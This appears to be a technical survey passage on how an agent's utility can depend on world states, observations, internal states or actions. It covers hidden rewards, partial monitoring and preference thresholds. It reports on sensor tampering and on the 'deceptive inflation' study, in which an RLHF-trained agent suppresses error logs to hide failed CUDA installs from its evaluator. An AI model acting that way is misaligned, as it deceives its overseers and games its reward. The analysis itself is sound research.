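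Alex Mennen's variant of AIXI (2012) avoids this problem because it keeps every model that fits the history. AIXI's formula already sums over programs, so Mennen replaces the total reward inside the sum with a utility U(q, a) that depends on the program q and the agent's whole sequence of actions a. The agent then maximises

Σ w(q) · U(q, a).

A program and a sequence of actions together determine everything that happens in the world the program describes, including events the agent will never perceive. U can depend on any of these events, so the agent gains nothing by changing its observations unless U rewards that. U must be bounded, since otherwise the sum may not converge.

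Someone still has to define U for every possible program. If the goal is John Smith's health, U has to locate John Smith in arbitrary code, so Hibbard's matching problem now arises for infinitely many models. The prior weights also matter more than in AIXI, because two programs may differ in utility yet produce the same observations whatever the agent does, in which case their relative weights never change.

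### Four possible inputs

A utility function could also depend on the agent itself. The framework of Cartesian world models starts from a POMDP, removes the reward and the discount factor, and adds the agent's internal states. It assumes a boundary between agent and environment. The state of the environment produces an observation, the observation changes the agent's internal state, the internal state determines an action, and the action changes the environment. A utility function can take any of these four things as its input, or several together, as the reward in a POMDP does. In the small case, the four basic types could look like this:

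| Input | What the agent wants | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| States of the environment | The world to be good | Makes an honest effort |
| Observations | The sensor to read "good" | Tampers with the sensor |
| Internal states | To be sure that the world is good | Makes an honest effort, unless it can alter its beliefs directly |
| Actions | To make an honest effort | Makes it, whatever the result |

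The third agent gains nothing from tampering alone. As long as it remembers what it did to the sensor, it will assign a probability of only 0.1 to the world being good. To gain anything, it would have to erase the memory as well, or change the belief directly.

An observer usually cannot tell from an agent's behaviour whether its utility function takes states of the world or observations as input. Alice might refuse to enter a perfect virtual reality because she cares about the real world, or because she has a utility function over observations that gives a very low value to the sight of the entrance. The first explanation is simpler, which is a reason to prefer it, but her refusal fits both. Similarly, an agent that did not know it could tamper with its sensor would make an honest effort whether it cared about the world or the sensor's reading. Designers who tested it only in that condition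 would not learn what it would do once it found out.

### When a hypothesis stops predicting

A utility function based on observations can be far more general than a sum of rewards. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI to utility functions that assign a number to each whole history of actions and observations, including infinitely long histories.

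Some of these functions leave the agent without a best policy. Suppose the agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step t has a utility of 1 − 1/t. Waiting one more step is always better, but never pressing the button has a utility of 0. Wyeth and Hutter avoid this problem by requiring the utility function to be continuous, which means roughly that two histories have nearly the same utility if they agree for long enough. The utility function in the example is not continuous, because the history in which the agent never presses the button agrees for a million steps with one whose utility is almost 1. Mennen noticed the same problem and solved it in much the same way.

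AIXI's hypotheses raise a harder problem, because they include programs that produce observations for a while and then run forever without producing another. No algorithm can identify all such programs, so AIXI cannot exclude them, and its probabilities for the next observation can add up to less than 1. For instance, a hypothesis might give probability 0.6 to "good" and 0.3 to "bad", leaving 0.1 unassigned. If every history that continues with "good" has a utility of 1 and every history that continues with "bad" has a utility of 0.2, we still have to decide what the missing 0.1 means before we can calculate an expected utility.

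Suppose an agent assigns probability 0.6 to a history with utility 1 and 0.3 to a history with utility 0.2. One option is to treat the missing 0.1 as the probability that the agent dies. The utility function then needs a value for histories that end. If death has utility d, the expected utility is 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.1d = 0.66 + 0.1d. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves that, for a reward-maximising agent, this probability of death is equivalent to a probability of entering a state where the reward is 0 for ever. An agent whose rewards are all negative will therefore try to die. The paper also proves that AIXI's estimate of its own risk of death, along the history it actually lives through, tends to zero however dangerous the environment is. This happens because AIXI can only collect evidence while it is alive, and every step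 it survives makes the environment look safer.

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that hypotheses tend to stop predicting when the agent is likely to die. They suggest treating the missing probability as ignorance instead. The hypothesis has failed to predict, and the missing 0.1 might belong to "good", to "bad" or partly to each. The agent then has a set of probability distributions, with the probability of "good" ranging from 0.6 to 0.7.

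To get a single value from such a set, they use the Choquet integral, which Gustave Choquet introduced in 1954. For a utility u that is never negative, it is

∫ ν(u ≥ b) db,

taken over all b from 0 upwards, where ν(u ≥ b) is the probability that the hypothesis definitely assigns to a utility of at least b. In the example, this probability is 1 for b up to 0.2, because even "bad" has that much utility, and 0.6 for b between 0.2 and 1. The integral is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68. Assigning the missing 0.1 to "bad" gives the same result, since 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68. For hypotheses of this kind, the Choquet integral is always the lowest expected utility that any distribution in the set allows, so an agent that maximises it prepares for the worst case.

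The two interpretations agree if the utility is a discounted sum of rewards, no reward is negative, and 0 is a possible reward. Under these conditions, the worst that can happen after a hypothesis stops predicting is a reward of 0 forever, which is equivalent to death. The interpretations can disagree if any of these conditions fails.

Wyeth and Hutter illustrate this with a "perilous" environment. At each step, the agent chooses 1 or 2 and receives that number as its reward. Whenever it chooses 2, the history ends with probability 1/2 before the reward arrives. The reward at step t has a discount factor of 2⁻ᵗ. Always choosing 1 is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. An agent that always chooses 2 receives the reward at step t with probability 2⁻ᵗ. On the death interpretation, this policy is therefore worth 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3, so the agent should choose 1.

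On the ignorance interpretation, Wyeth and Hutter note, always choosing 2 is worth more than 2/3, because 0 is not a possible reward. Their definitions also determine how much more. The worst that can follow the end of the predictions is now a reward of 1 at every step. The hypothesis leaves a probability of 1 − 2⁻ᵗ unassigned by step t, so this adds the sum of 2⁻ᵗ(1 − 2⁻ᵗ) over all t, which is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. The total is 4/3, and the agent should choose 2. Similar calculations cover two variations on the example:

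| Possible rewards | Always choosing 1 | Always choosing 2, if the gap means death | Always choosing 2, if it means ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| 0, 1 and 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| −1 and −2 | −1 | −2/3 | −2 |

In the second row, adding 0 to the list of possible rewards reverses the agent's choice under the ignorance interpretation, even though the hypothesis never predicts a reward of 0. In the third row, the environment turns each reward into a loss. An agent that expects to die takes the risk because death would end its losses, while an agent that fears the worst avoids the risk.

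The ignorance interpretation also has a computational advantage. For suitable utility functions, a computer can approximate the value of a policy with estimates that rise towards it and never fall. If a longer calculation shows that a hypothesis predicts further ahead than it seemed to, the computer replaces an assumed worst case with an outcome that is at least as good. On the death interpretation, the same discovery can lower the estimate, for example when rewards are negative.

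Wyeth and Hutter call their analysis exploratory and concede that ignorance does not by itself justify pessimism. One could instead ignore the missing probability and rescale the rest. In the example with "good" and "bad", this gives 0.66/0.9 = 0.73, compared with 0.68 for the Choquet integral.

### Preferences over observations in active inference

Active inference is a theory of perception and decision-making that represents a goal as a target probability distribution. The agent prefers plans whose predicted results are close to the target. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) relates the target to reward by giving an outcome with reward R a target probability proportional to exp(R). The target can cover states, observations or, as in that paper, both.

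Champion, Bowman and colleagues, in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, show that a designer cannot freely choose target probabilities for both states and observations if the states are hidden. Suppose a sensor is right 60% of the time, whether the world is good or bad. If the target probability of a good world is c, the sensor will read "good" with probability 0.6c + 0.4(1 − c) = 0.4 + 0.2c, which lies between 0.4 and 0.6. For the sensor to read "good" with probability 0.8, c would have to be 2 and the target for a bad world would have to be −1, and neither is a probability. The designer can choose freely only if each state produces its own distinct observation, in which case the states are not hidden.

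The restriction applies only to agents that need targets over both states and observations. Champion and colleagues emphasise that existing systems work with either one alone. They consider targets over states safer, because any such target implies a valid one over observations. But they add that targets over observations may be more practical when the agent has to learn its states, since the states a neural network learns can be hard to interpret. The same difficulty applies to Hibbard's specifications, because a designer cannot easily refer to a state that the agent has yet to learn.

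An ordinary utility function does not have this restriction because its values do not have to be probabilities. With the same sensor, a designer who wants a utility of 1 for a good world and 0 for a bad one can assign 3 to the reading "good" and −2 to the reading "bad". The expected utility is then 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 2 = 1 in a good world and 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 2 = 0 in a bad one. But these values are correct only while the sensor stays 60% accurate. An agent that made the sensor always read "good" would get 3 at every step, three times the expected utility of a world that was always good.

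## Goals that no observation can check

A utility function over hidden states can give different values to two states that no observation could distinguish. Kosoy (2019), in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, asks when an agent can learn to pursue a reward that it does not perceive. Her opening example is Alice, who lives in Dominica and donates to the Against Malaria Foundation to save someone in Africa. Alice usually won't see the result when it happens, and may never see it, but her goal is ordinary. Kosoy shows that an agent cannot learn to pursue some hidden rewards, and defines a class of rewards that avoids this problem.

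### A reward that no experiment can reveal

Kosoy's first example has three states, with rewards of 1/2, 0 and 1. The agent starts in the state worth 1/2 and has two actions, plus and minus. On one hypothesis, plus always leads to the state worth 1 and minus to the state worth 0. On the other, it is the other way round. The best action at every step is therefore plus on the first hypothesis and minus on the second. The agent knows what each state is worth, but it receives the same observation whatever happens, so it can never learn which hypothesis is true. It could correct a mistake in one move, since it can reach either state from anywhere, but it has no way to detect the mistake.

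Expected-utility theory can handle this case if we replace the hidden reward with its expected value given the agent's history, just as we earlier turned a utility over states into one over histories. Kosoy notes that this replacement preserves the expected utility of every policy. In the example, if the two hypotheses are equally likely, the expected reward is 1/2 at every step. With a discount factor γ, every policy is then worth 1/(2(1 − γ)), which is 5 if γ is 0.9, so the agent is indifferent between its actions.

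Learning theorists often apply a stricter standard, Bayesian regret. This is the expected utility of a reference agent that knows the true environment from the start, minus the learner's expected utility, averaged over the prior. In the example, the reference agent gets 1/2 at the first step and 1 at every later step, for a total of 1/2 + γ/(1 − γ), or 9.5, so the learner's regret is 4.5.

Bayesian regret changes if we replace the hidden reward with its expected value. The reference agent then also gets 1/2 at every step, because the expected value comes from the prior and not from the true environment. Both agents get a total of 5, so the regret is zero. This makes it look as if the learner already knows everything it needs to, when it actually has no way to learn about the hidden reward.

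Multiplying the regret by 1 − γ gives an average regret per step, which is γ/2 in this example. As γ approaches 1 and the future counts for more, this average approaches 1/2, whereas it would approach zero in a problem that an agent can learn.

### States defined by what the agent could observe

Kosoy attributes the problem to attaching rewards to states that are only labels in a model, as if Alice cared about a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose condition made no difference to anything she could observe. Kosoy proposes attaching rewards to "instrumental states" instead. For each action, an instrumental state specifies the probability of each observation and the instrumental state that follows each possible observation. It therefore fixes the probability of every future sequence of observations under every policy. Two instrumental states that give the same probabilities under every policy are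 the same state. All three states in the example are the same instrumental state, so they would have to have the same reward.

An instrumental reward function assigns a number to each instrumental state and satisfies two conditions. It is continuous in the same sense as Wyeth and Hutter's utility functions, with predictions in place of histories. It is also affine:

R(pμ + (1 − p)ν) = pR(μ) + (1 − p)R(ν).

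Here μ and ν are instrumental states, and pμ + (1 − p)ν is the instrumental state of an environment that is in μ with probability p and in ν otherwise.

A box with two buttons shows why the reward has to be affine. Each button either beeps or stays silent, and the box works only once, so the agent can press only one of them. In one shipment, half the boxes beep for both buttons and half for neither. In another, half beep only for the left button and half only for the right. A box drawn at random from either shipment has a 50% chance of beeping whichever button the agent presses, so it is in the same instrumental state in both cases.

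Suppose the agent wants boxes whose buttons match, with a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, a random box is worth its expected reward. A box from the first shipment would be worth 1 and a box from the second 0, although no test could tell the shipments apart. The affine condition rules out this reward. It allows a reward equal to the chance that the left button beeps, which makes a box from either shipment worth 1/2.

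Kosoy's first theorem links these rewards to experiments. An experiment is a policy that is certain to stop eventually in any environment, together with a bounded score for each history it might produce. She proves that the expected score of any experiment is an instrumental reward function. Conversely, every instrumental reward function with values between 0 and 1 is the expected score of some experiment with scores between −2 and 2. For example, if a box's reward is the average of the probabilities that its left and right buttons beep when pressed, the agent can match that reward in expectation by tossing a coin to choose a button, pressing it, and scoring 1 for a beep and 0 for silence.

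The score is an unbiased estimate of the reward for the state in which the experiment began, but a single score can be far off. For example, a box that beeps only for the left button is worth 1/2 but always scores 0 or 1. The experiment may also destroy what it measures, as when the agent uses up the box.

### The cost of looking

Kosoy illustrates this with Clippy, an imaginary agent that wants paperclips. Clippy has a closed box with levers on the outside. The levers control mechanical arms that can shape scrap metal inside, while mice run about and wreck things. Sounds from the box only hint at what is happening. Clippy can open a shutter and see the metal through a window, but this makes the arms move chaotically and ruins whatever they have made. Clippy can open the shutter occasionally to learn which ways of pulling the levers work, but to have paperclips it must keep the shutter closed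 most of the time, so it never sees the ones it keeps.

A reward can be hidden even if the state is not. Kosoy describes a robot that has to sort gold and silver balls by weight. It sees every ball and its colour, but it doesn't know which metal is heavier until it runs an experiment.

Kosoy proves an upper bound on regret for problems like the robot's, in which the agent observes every state but has to discover what the states are worth. Her bound on regret per step shrinks roughly as the cube root of 1 − γ, compared with the square root if the agent perceives its reward. If 1 − γ is one millionth, the cube root is 0.01 and the square root is 0.001, so hidden rewards can make learning much slower. The result requires that the experiments have bounded expected length and that the environment has no traps, meaning mistakes the agent can never recover from. It does not cover hidden states,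 which Kosoy left for later work.

Partial monitoring is a simpler framework with the same trade-off. Kosoy calls it closely related to hers, though in its usual form nothing carries over from one round to the next. Balagopalan, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Contextual Partial Monitoring with General Function Approximation*, describe a learner that chooses an action a while the environment produces a hidden outcome o. The learner incurs a loss L(a, o), which it does not see. It sees only a feedback symbol Φ(a, o). One of their examples is a spam filter that can pay a cost c to ask the recipient:

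| Action | Loss if the message is spam | Loss if it is not | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the recipient | c | c | The correct label |
| Deliver to the inbox | 1 | 0 | None |
| Move to the spam folder | 0 | 1 | None |

A game is globally observable if, for every pair of actions a and b, there is a function w such that

L(a, o) − L(b, o) = Σ w(k, Φ(k, o)) for every outcome o,

where the sum runs over all the actions k. In other words, the feedback from all the actions together must contain enough information to recover the difference in loss between any two of them. Delivering a message to the inbox costs 1 more than moving it to the spam folder if it is spam, and 1 less if it isn't. The recipient's answer is enough to recover this difference, so the game is globally observable.

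If the filter cannot ask, the feedback is the same for both outcomes, so no w can equal 1 for one and −1 for the other. The game is then "hopeless", and regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, T. The filter is in the same position as the agent in Kosoy's three-state example.

In a globally observable game, the best achievable regret grows either as T^(2/3) or as √T, unless a single action is best for every outcome. The √T rate is achievable if the game is also locally observable, which means that the learner can recover the difference between any two neighbouring actions from the feedback of those two actions alone. Two actions are neighbours if a slight change in the outcome probabilities can make one best instead of the other.

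Which case applies to the spam filter depends on c, the loss from asking. Picking the likelier folder has an expected loss of at most 1/2, so if c is above 1/2, asking is never the best action for the current round. The filter has to accept extra loss to learn, and its regret grows as T^(2/3). If c is below 1/2, asking is the best action whenever the filter is unsure enough, so it learns without accepting extra loss, and its regret grows as √T. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and √T is 1,000. Kosoy's cube-root bound corresponds to T^(2/3) growth.

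Global observability concerns only the differences in reward between actions. Suppose that every action earns 0.3 less on days when some unobservable condition holds. The differences stay the same, so the learner chooses as well as before. A hidden part of the reward prevents learning only if the agent's choices can affect it. Kosoy's definition excludes this reward because it depends on something unobservable, so the definition is stricter here than learning requires.

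Work on monitored Markov decision processes, in which a separate "monitor" determines when the agent sees its reward, uses a similar criterion. In an example from *Beyond Optimism* (2024), the agent can press a button that turns monitoring on, but it receives a penalty while monitoring is on, so it has to act suboptimally to learn what is optimal. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) calls a Mon-MDP solvable if at least one policy is optimal for all the reward functions that the agent cannot distinguish, so the agent may know what to do even if it never knows its reward.

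Observing rarely is a much smaller obstacle than never observing at all. Ryabchenko and Mou (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Action-Triggered Observations*, study an agent that usually sees neither its state nor its reward. Each action has some probability of revealing the current state and the total reward since the last such report. For a doctor, an invasive test would reveal more than a gentle one but carry more risk. Under a common assumption about the environment's structure, their method's regret over K episodes grows as √K, the known rate for agents that see everything. However, they measure regret against the best policy with the same limits on observation, so it does not include what the agent loses by seeing so little.

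### What the restriction excludes

Alice's goal satisfies Kosoy's condition even if she never learns what her donation achieved. The condition requires only that some experiment for checking the result exists, and Alice could travel to Africa and measure the health of the people her donation might save.

A goal that concerns someone beyond the reach of any experiment is harder to express as an instrumental reward function. Suppose Alice's friend is about to leave on a ship that can never send word back. Once the ship is gone, everything Alice could observe is the same whether it arrives or sinks, so an instrumental reward function has to assign both cases the same reward. Yet Alice has good reason to inspect the hull before the ship sails. We could reward her for a sound hull, which she can check, but then she would care about the hull rather than her friend.

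Alice's original goal is coherent by the standards of expected utility. She can assign probabilities to the ship's arrival, perhaps from what she knows of similar ships, and act on them. But she has no way to correct those probabilities if they are wrong about this ship. Kosoy's restriction is therefore best understood as a condition for learning to pursue a goal. It doesn't show that goals outside the class are meaningless or irrational.

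*Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations* (Baisero and Amato, 2021) gives an example of an agent that can pursue a goal it could not have learned. The agent walks back and forth along a corridor of five cells. It earns a reward for picking up a load at one end when it is empty, and for dropping the load at the other end. Its observations depend on whether it is at the loading end, at the unloading end or in between, but not on whether it is carrying a load. There are ten states, one loaded and one empty for each cell, and no future observation can distinguish the two states for the same cell.

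An agent with a correct model still knows whether it is loaded, because it remembers where it has been. But an agent that did not already know that visiting one end loads it could not learn this from experience. Kosoy allows for rewards that depend on both the history and the instrumental state, which she calls "semi-instrumental". The agent can estimate such a reward only if it remembers its whole history. As a model of goal-directed behaviour, she prefers the narrower class of rewards that depend only on the instrumental state, because for every policy, some semi-instrumental reward makes it optimal (see the later discussion of coherence).

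Baisero and Amato studied predictive state representations, which have no hidden states to attach rewards to. They prove a condition much like Kosoy's. A linear reward on such a representation can reproduce the original reward exactly if and only if the original is a linear combination of the probabilities, from each state, that certain sequences of actions would produce certain observations. The reward in the corridor fails this condition. The closest reward that ignores the load averages the original reward over the two states in each pair, so the agent gets half the prize at either end, loaded or not. It then does best by staying near one end and never carrying anything across. Baisero and Amato found that a non-trivial number of the POMDPs in a public collection also fail the condition.

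Kosoy discusses a goal that her definition cannot easily express. A bodyguard robot may have to save its client by blocking bullets with its own body, which will destroy the robot. Her formalism assumes that actions and observations go on forever, so the simplest way to represent death is a special observation that the agent receives at every step after it dies and never before. Death is then a single instrumental state with a fixed reward. If that reward is low, the robot will not step in front of the bullets even to save its client, and if it is high, the robot gets the same high reward for a death that saves no one.

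Kosoy considers three ways around this. First, the robot could expect to become a "ghost", which continues to observe the world but cannot affect it. Its observations would then depend on whether its client lives or dies, but Kosoy considers this too fragile to rely on. Second, the designers could give up on learning and define many dead states that look the same but have different rewards. The robot could then prefer a useful death, but there would be no guarantee that it learns to act well. Third, the agent could consult an external adviser who knows which irreversible actions are acceptable, which Kosoy finds more promising. The rewards of dead states could then be arbitrary, but those of living states would still have to be instrumental. She thinks a regret bound plausibly exists for such an agent but does not prove one.

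### Learning a goal from someone who sees less

In the cases so far, the agent could not see the reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train language models, the reward comes from a person's judgements, and that person may see less than the agent does. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what a learning system can infer in that case.

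In a simple version of the method, a person compares two sequences of states, s and s′, and chooses the better one. The standard model assumes that the person chooses s with probability

σ(β(G(s) − G(s′))), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

G is the return, the discounted sum of the rewards in a sequence, and β measures how reliably the person picks the sequence with the higher return. Each probability corresponds to exactly one difference in return. With unlimited comparisons, the system can therefore work out G up to an added constant, and the constant does not affect which policy is best.

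Lang and colleagues suppose that the person sees only observations, forms a belief about the states behind them, and judges each sequence by its expected return under that belief. If the system still assumes that the person sees everything, it learns how good a sequence looks rather than how good it is. In their example, an agent installs CUDA and can suppress error messages in the log, which is all the person sees. If the person is not suspicious enough of a log without errors, the agent learns to hide its failures. This resembles tampering with a sensor, except that the agent alters the person's observations instead of its own.

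Lang and colleagues say a policy exhibits "deceptive inflation" when, compared with the best policy, it looks better and the person overestimates its return by more. In the opposite failure, "overjustification", the agent gives up some true return so that the person underestimates its return by less. For instance, an agent that installs the NumPy package might print a long log that the person would rather not read, only to show that it did the work. Lang and colleagues prove that, if each state always produces the same observation, a policy that looks best but isn't has at least one of these faults when compared with a truly best policy that doesn't look best.

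The system can do better if it knows what the person believes after each sequence of observations. Lang and colleagues prove that another return function G̃ would then produce exactly the same feedback as G if and only if

G̃ = G + G′ + c,

where c is a constant and G′ satisfies two conditions. The expected value of G′ under the person's beliefs must be zero after every sequence of observations, and G′ must itself be the discounted sum of some rewards for individual states. If the only such G′ is zero everywhere, the feedback determines the return function up to a constant. Otherwise some ambiguity remains, however many comparisons the person makes.

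In the CUDA task, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed errors. Suppose the person considers both cases equally likely after seeing a success, and the true returns are 6 without suppression and 4 with it. The feedback then determines only the average, 5. Returns of −90 without suppression and 100 with it have the same average, and a system that inferred these returns would teach the agent to hide errors even though it models the person correctly. The NumPy task has no such ambiguity, because no change in the returns that leaves the feedback the same can be written as a sum of rewards for individual states.

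Lang and colleagues tested both tasks with a simulated person whose beliefs the system knew exactly:

| Task | Simulated person's belief | Policy if the system assumes a full view | Policy if it models the person's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 0.5 that a silent log hides a failure | Hides errors | Hides errors |
| CUDA | 0.9 that a silent log hides a failure | Installs openly | Skips the installation (optimal) |
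| NumPy | 0.9 that a silent log means success | Skips the installation | Installs with the default log (optimal) |
| NumPy | 0.1 that a silent log means success | Installs with a long log | Installs with the default log (optimal) |

The standard method never found the optimal policy, while the system that modelled the person's view found it in three of the four cases. Lang and colleagues attribute its one failure to the remaining ambiguity. Their theory also predicts ambiguity in the second case, where they attribute the system's success to luck. The problems were tiny and the evaluator was simulated, so the results show that the correction can work, but not that it would work for real people.

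A system would rarely know a real person's beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that, when there is no ambiguity, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred return. When there is ambiguity, the correction can lead to worse policies than the uncorrected method does. This happens in one case they construct, for some of the return functions that fit the feedback. They acknowledge that people do not form beliefs about the entire state of a complex environment, and suggest modelling what people expect about the few features that matter to them.

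Another option they mention is to combine cheap judgements based on a partial view with expensive ones based on a full view. Balagopalan and colleagues' other example involves a decision of this kind, made by a service with a cheap language model and an expensive one. If the service gives the user the cheap model's answer, it never finds out whether that answer was wrong. If it consults the expensive model, it pays 1 and learns whether the two agree. This game is globally observable, and their method performs better on it than the earlier methods they compare it with. But they assume the expensive model is always correct, so the service cannot detect a mistake that both models make, however often it consults the expensive one.

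## Measurements of limited precision

Even when an agent measures the right quantity, it may get the same reading for values with different utilities, as with a ruler marked in millimetres. Theorists have modelled such an agent in two ways, which lead to very different behaviour. The agent either averages its utility over all the values that fit the reading, or treats values as equal when the difference between them is too small to notice.

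### Acting on a reading

A partition divides the states into groups, called cells, so that every state belongs to exactly one cell. An instrument without random error produces a partition, in which two states share a cell if they give the same reading. After the reading the agent knows the cell c and nothing more, so an act a is worth

EU(a | c) = Σ p(s | c) u(a, s),

where the sum runs over the states in c, and p(s | c) is the probability of s divided by the total probability of the cell. This is the conditional expectation of utility given the reading. Since the agent cannot tell the states in a cell apart, it has to act the same way in all of them.

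Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, model AI systems along these lines. In one of their examples, a medical system chooses between two treatments for patients who differ in ways that nobody observes. There are five types of patient, all equally likely:

| Type of patient | Blood pressure | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | Fails | Works |
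| 2 | Poor | Fails | Works |
| 3 | Poor | Works | Fails |
| 4 | Good | Works | Works |
| 5 | Poor | Fails | Fails |

Suppose the system can read a patient's blood pressure but not the patient's type, and that its utility is 1 if the treatment works and 0 if it fails. For a patient with good blood pressure, treatment A has an expected utility of 1/2 and treatment B has 1. For a patient with poor blood pressure, both have an expected utility of 1/3, so the system is indifferent, even though the choice determines whether treatment works for patients of types 2 and 3. Across all patients, the system can achieve an average utility of at most 3/5, compared with 4/5 if it could see the types.

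If the instrument also makes random errors, as the agent's hearing does in the tiger problem, the agent averages its utility over its updated belief state. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a robot that is unsure how far it is from a charging station, and suggests representing its belief by a normal distribution so that it stores only a mean and a variance. Suppose the robot's battery will last another 100 metres and its distance estimate has a standard deviation of 5 metres. The robot will reach the station with probability 0.84 if the mean is 95 metres, and 0.79 if the mean is 96 metres. The extra metre makes setting out less attractive, even though it is well within the instrument's error.

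### A digit beyond the reading

In some problems, a reading gives no information about utility. Suppose x is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and an instrument reports its first k binary digits. The first digit shows which half of the range contains x, the second shows which half of that half, and so on, so k digits narrow x to an interval of width 2⁻ᵏ. The agent has to guess the n-th digit, and its utility is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.

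If n is no greater than k, the agent can read the n-th digit off the instrument. If n is greater than k, the cell consists of 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ strips of equal width, in which the digit is alternately 0 and 1. Each value fills half the cell, so either guess has an expected utility of 1/2. For example, a three-digit reading of 0.101 places x between 0.625 and 0.75. The fifth digit is 0 in the first and third quarters of that cell and 1 in the second and fourth.

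The utility function is well defined. If x is 0.7, its fifth binary digit is 0, so guessing 0 has a utility of 1 and guessing 1 has a utility of 0. (Some fractions have two binary expansions, and for those we pick one.) The agent's preferences are also coherent. It has no reason to prefer one guess to the other, but it prefers guessing to a certain utility of 0.4, and prefers a certain utility of 0.6 to guessing.

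A slightly more precise instrument may not help. An agent that needs the fifth digit of a measurement gains nothing when its instrument improves from three digits to four, and then gains 1/2 when the instrument improves to five.

The odds are exactly even only because every value of x was equally likely. If larger values are more likely, with a probability density of 2x, then an agent that has measured nothing should give the n-th digit a probability of 1/2 + 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ of being 1. That is 0.75 for the first digit but only 0.5005 for the tenth, so the prior also soon becomes almost useless for predicting digits.

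How much an agent loses through a coarse reading therefore depends on how quickly its utility varies within a cell. If the utility were x itself, a reading of 0.101 would give an expected utility of 0.6875, and the true utility would be within 0.0625 of that. Few people value the fifth binary digit of a quantity for its own sake, but digits far after the point can affect later outcomes, because small differences grow in chaotic systems.

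### Luce's cups of coffee

Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, treated limited precision as a property of the preferences themselves. In the paper's example, a person prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. There are 401 cups, ranging from one cube to five in steps of a hundredth of a cube. The person cannot taste a difference of a hundredth of a cube, so they are indifferent between each cup and the next. But they prefer the first cup to the last, so their indifference is not transitive.

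Economists usually assume that preferences form a weak order, which is a complete and transitive ranking that allows ties. Jamison and Lau (1973), in *Semiorders and the Theory of Choice*, point out that this implies almost perfect powers of discrimination. Luce's alternative is the semiorder, in which the agent prefers x to y if and only if

u(x) > u(y) + δ.

The agent is indifferent between two options if their utilities differ by no more than δ, a fixed positive threshold. Strict preference is still transitive, because if x's utility exceeds y's by more than δ and y's exceeds z's by more than δ, then x's exceeds z's by more than 2δ. But indifference is not always transitive, since the agent can be indifferent between x and y and between y and z, yet prefer x to z.

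Suppose the drinker's utility falls by 1 for each cube of sugar, and their threshold is half a cube. A trader can then lead them to a worse cup:

1. The drinker holds the cup with one cube. The trader offers a cup with one and a half cubes in exchange. The difference does not exceed the threshold, so the drinker is indifferent and willing to swap.
2. The trader offers a cup with two cubes, then one with two and a half, and so on. After eight swaps, the drinker holds the cup with five cubes.
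3. The trader offers the original cup back for a price. It is better by four cubes, far more than the threshold, so the drinker pays.

The drinker could avoid this by refusing to swap whenever they are indifferent. But if they started with five cubes and the trader offered them half a cube less each time, they would refuse every offer and keep the worst cup.

Refusing to swap cups that seem the same doesn't help either if the trader adds a penny to each offer and the drinker, finding no difference between the cups, decides on the money. The drinker then strictly prefers every swap. If they would also pay a pound to get from five cubes back to one, the trader pays out 8 pence, collects a pound and can start again. The drinker's strict preferences now form a cycle, which is impossible in a semiorder. The cycle arises because they apply the threshold only to the coffee, and ignore the coffee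 whenever the difference is below that threshold.

Voorhoeve and Binmore's *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making* discusses a way of choosing that the psychologist Amos Tversky and the economist Ariel Rubinstein had studied. People first look for an option that is better in every respect. If there isn't one, they ignore any respects in which the options are similar and decide based on the others. They weigh one respect against another only if that fails.

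Suppose an employer scores three applicants for intelligence and experience. The employer prefers the more intelligent of any two applicants, unless their intelligence scores differ by at most one point, in which case the employer prefers the more experienced. The applicants score 2, 3 and 4 for intelligence and 6, 4 and 2 for experience. The employer prefers the first applicant to the second and the second to the third for their experience, but prefers the third to the first for their intelligence. Tversky produced cycles like this in experiments. When he told his subjects what they had done, they typically thought they had made a mistake. Voorhoeve and Binmore think the employer's method is not always irrational, because it saves effort and few situations are designed to exploit it.

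### Why averaging defeats the trader

Now suppose the drinker has an equally poor palate but no threshold in their preferences. We can model the palate as a meter that rounds the sugar to the nearest whole cube. If the drinker knows only the meter's reading, the trader can still get them to swap the cup with one cube for a cup with 1.49, because the meter reads "one" for both and so they have the same expected utility. The drinker is worse off without knowing it. But they won't pay to undo the swap, and they will refuse a cup with 1.5 cubes, for which the meter reads "two". Having the same reading is a transitive relation, so however many swaps between tied cups they accept, they will never prefer the cup they started with to the one they hold.

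Voorhoeve and Binmore use a similar meter, which registers only whole kilovolts, to argue against the idea that a small enough change always goes unnoticed. If the voltage rises from zero in tiny steps, the display must change from 0 to 1 at one of them.

The drinker does better still if they know that each cup has more sugar than the last. Each swap then slightly shifts their probability distribution over the sugar content and lowers the cup's expected utility, whether or not they can taste the change. Suppose each extra cube costs them the equivalent of 25 pence, so that moving from one cube to five costs them £1. A swap that adds half a cube costs 12.5 pence, so they will refuse to make it for a penny. A swap that adds a hundredth of a cube costs a quarter of a penny, so they will make it for a penny. If they accept all 400 of these smaller swaps, they will receive £4 and end up with a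 cup worth £1 less to them, a net gain of £3.

A palate with random error gives the same result. Suppose each sip gives an estimate of the sugar with a standard deviation of half a cube. One sip from each of two neighbouring cups would rank them correctly only 50.6% of the time, and ranking them correctly 90% of the time would take about 8,200 pairs of sips. Nobody could detect the difference in practice, but 400 such differences add up to four cubes.

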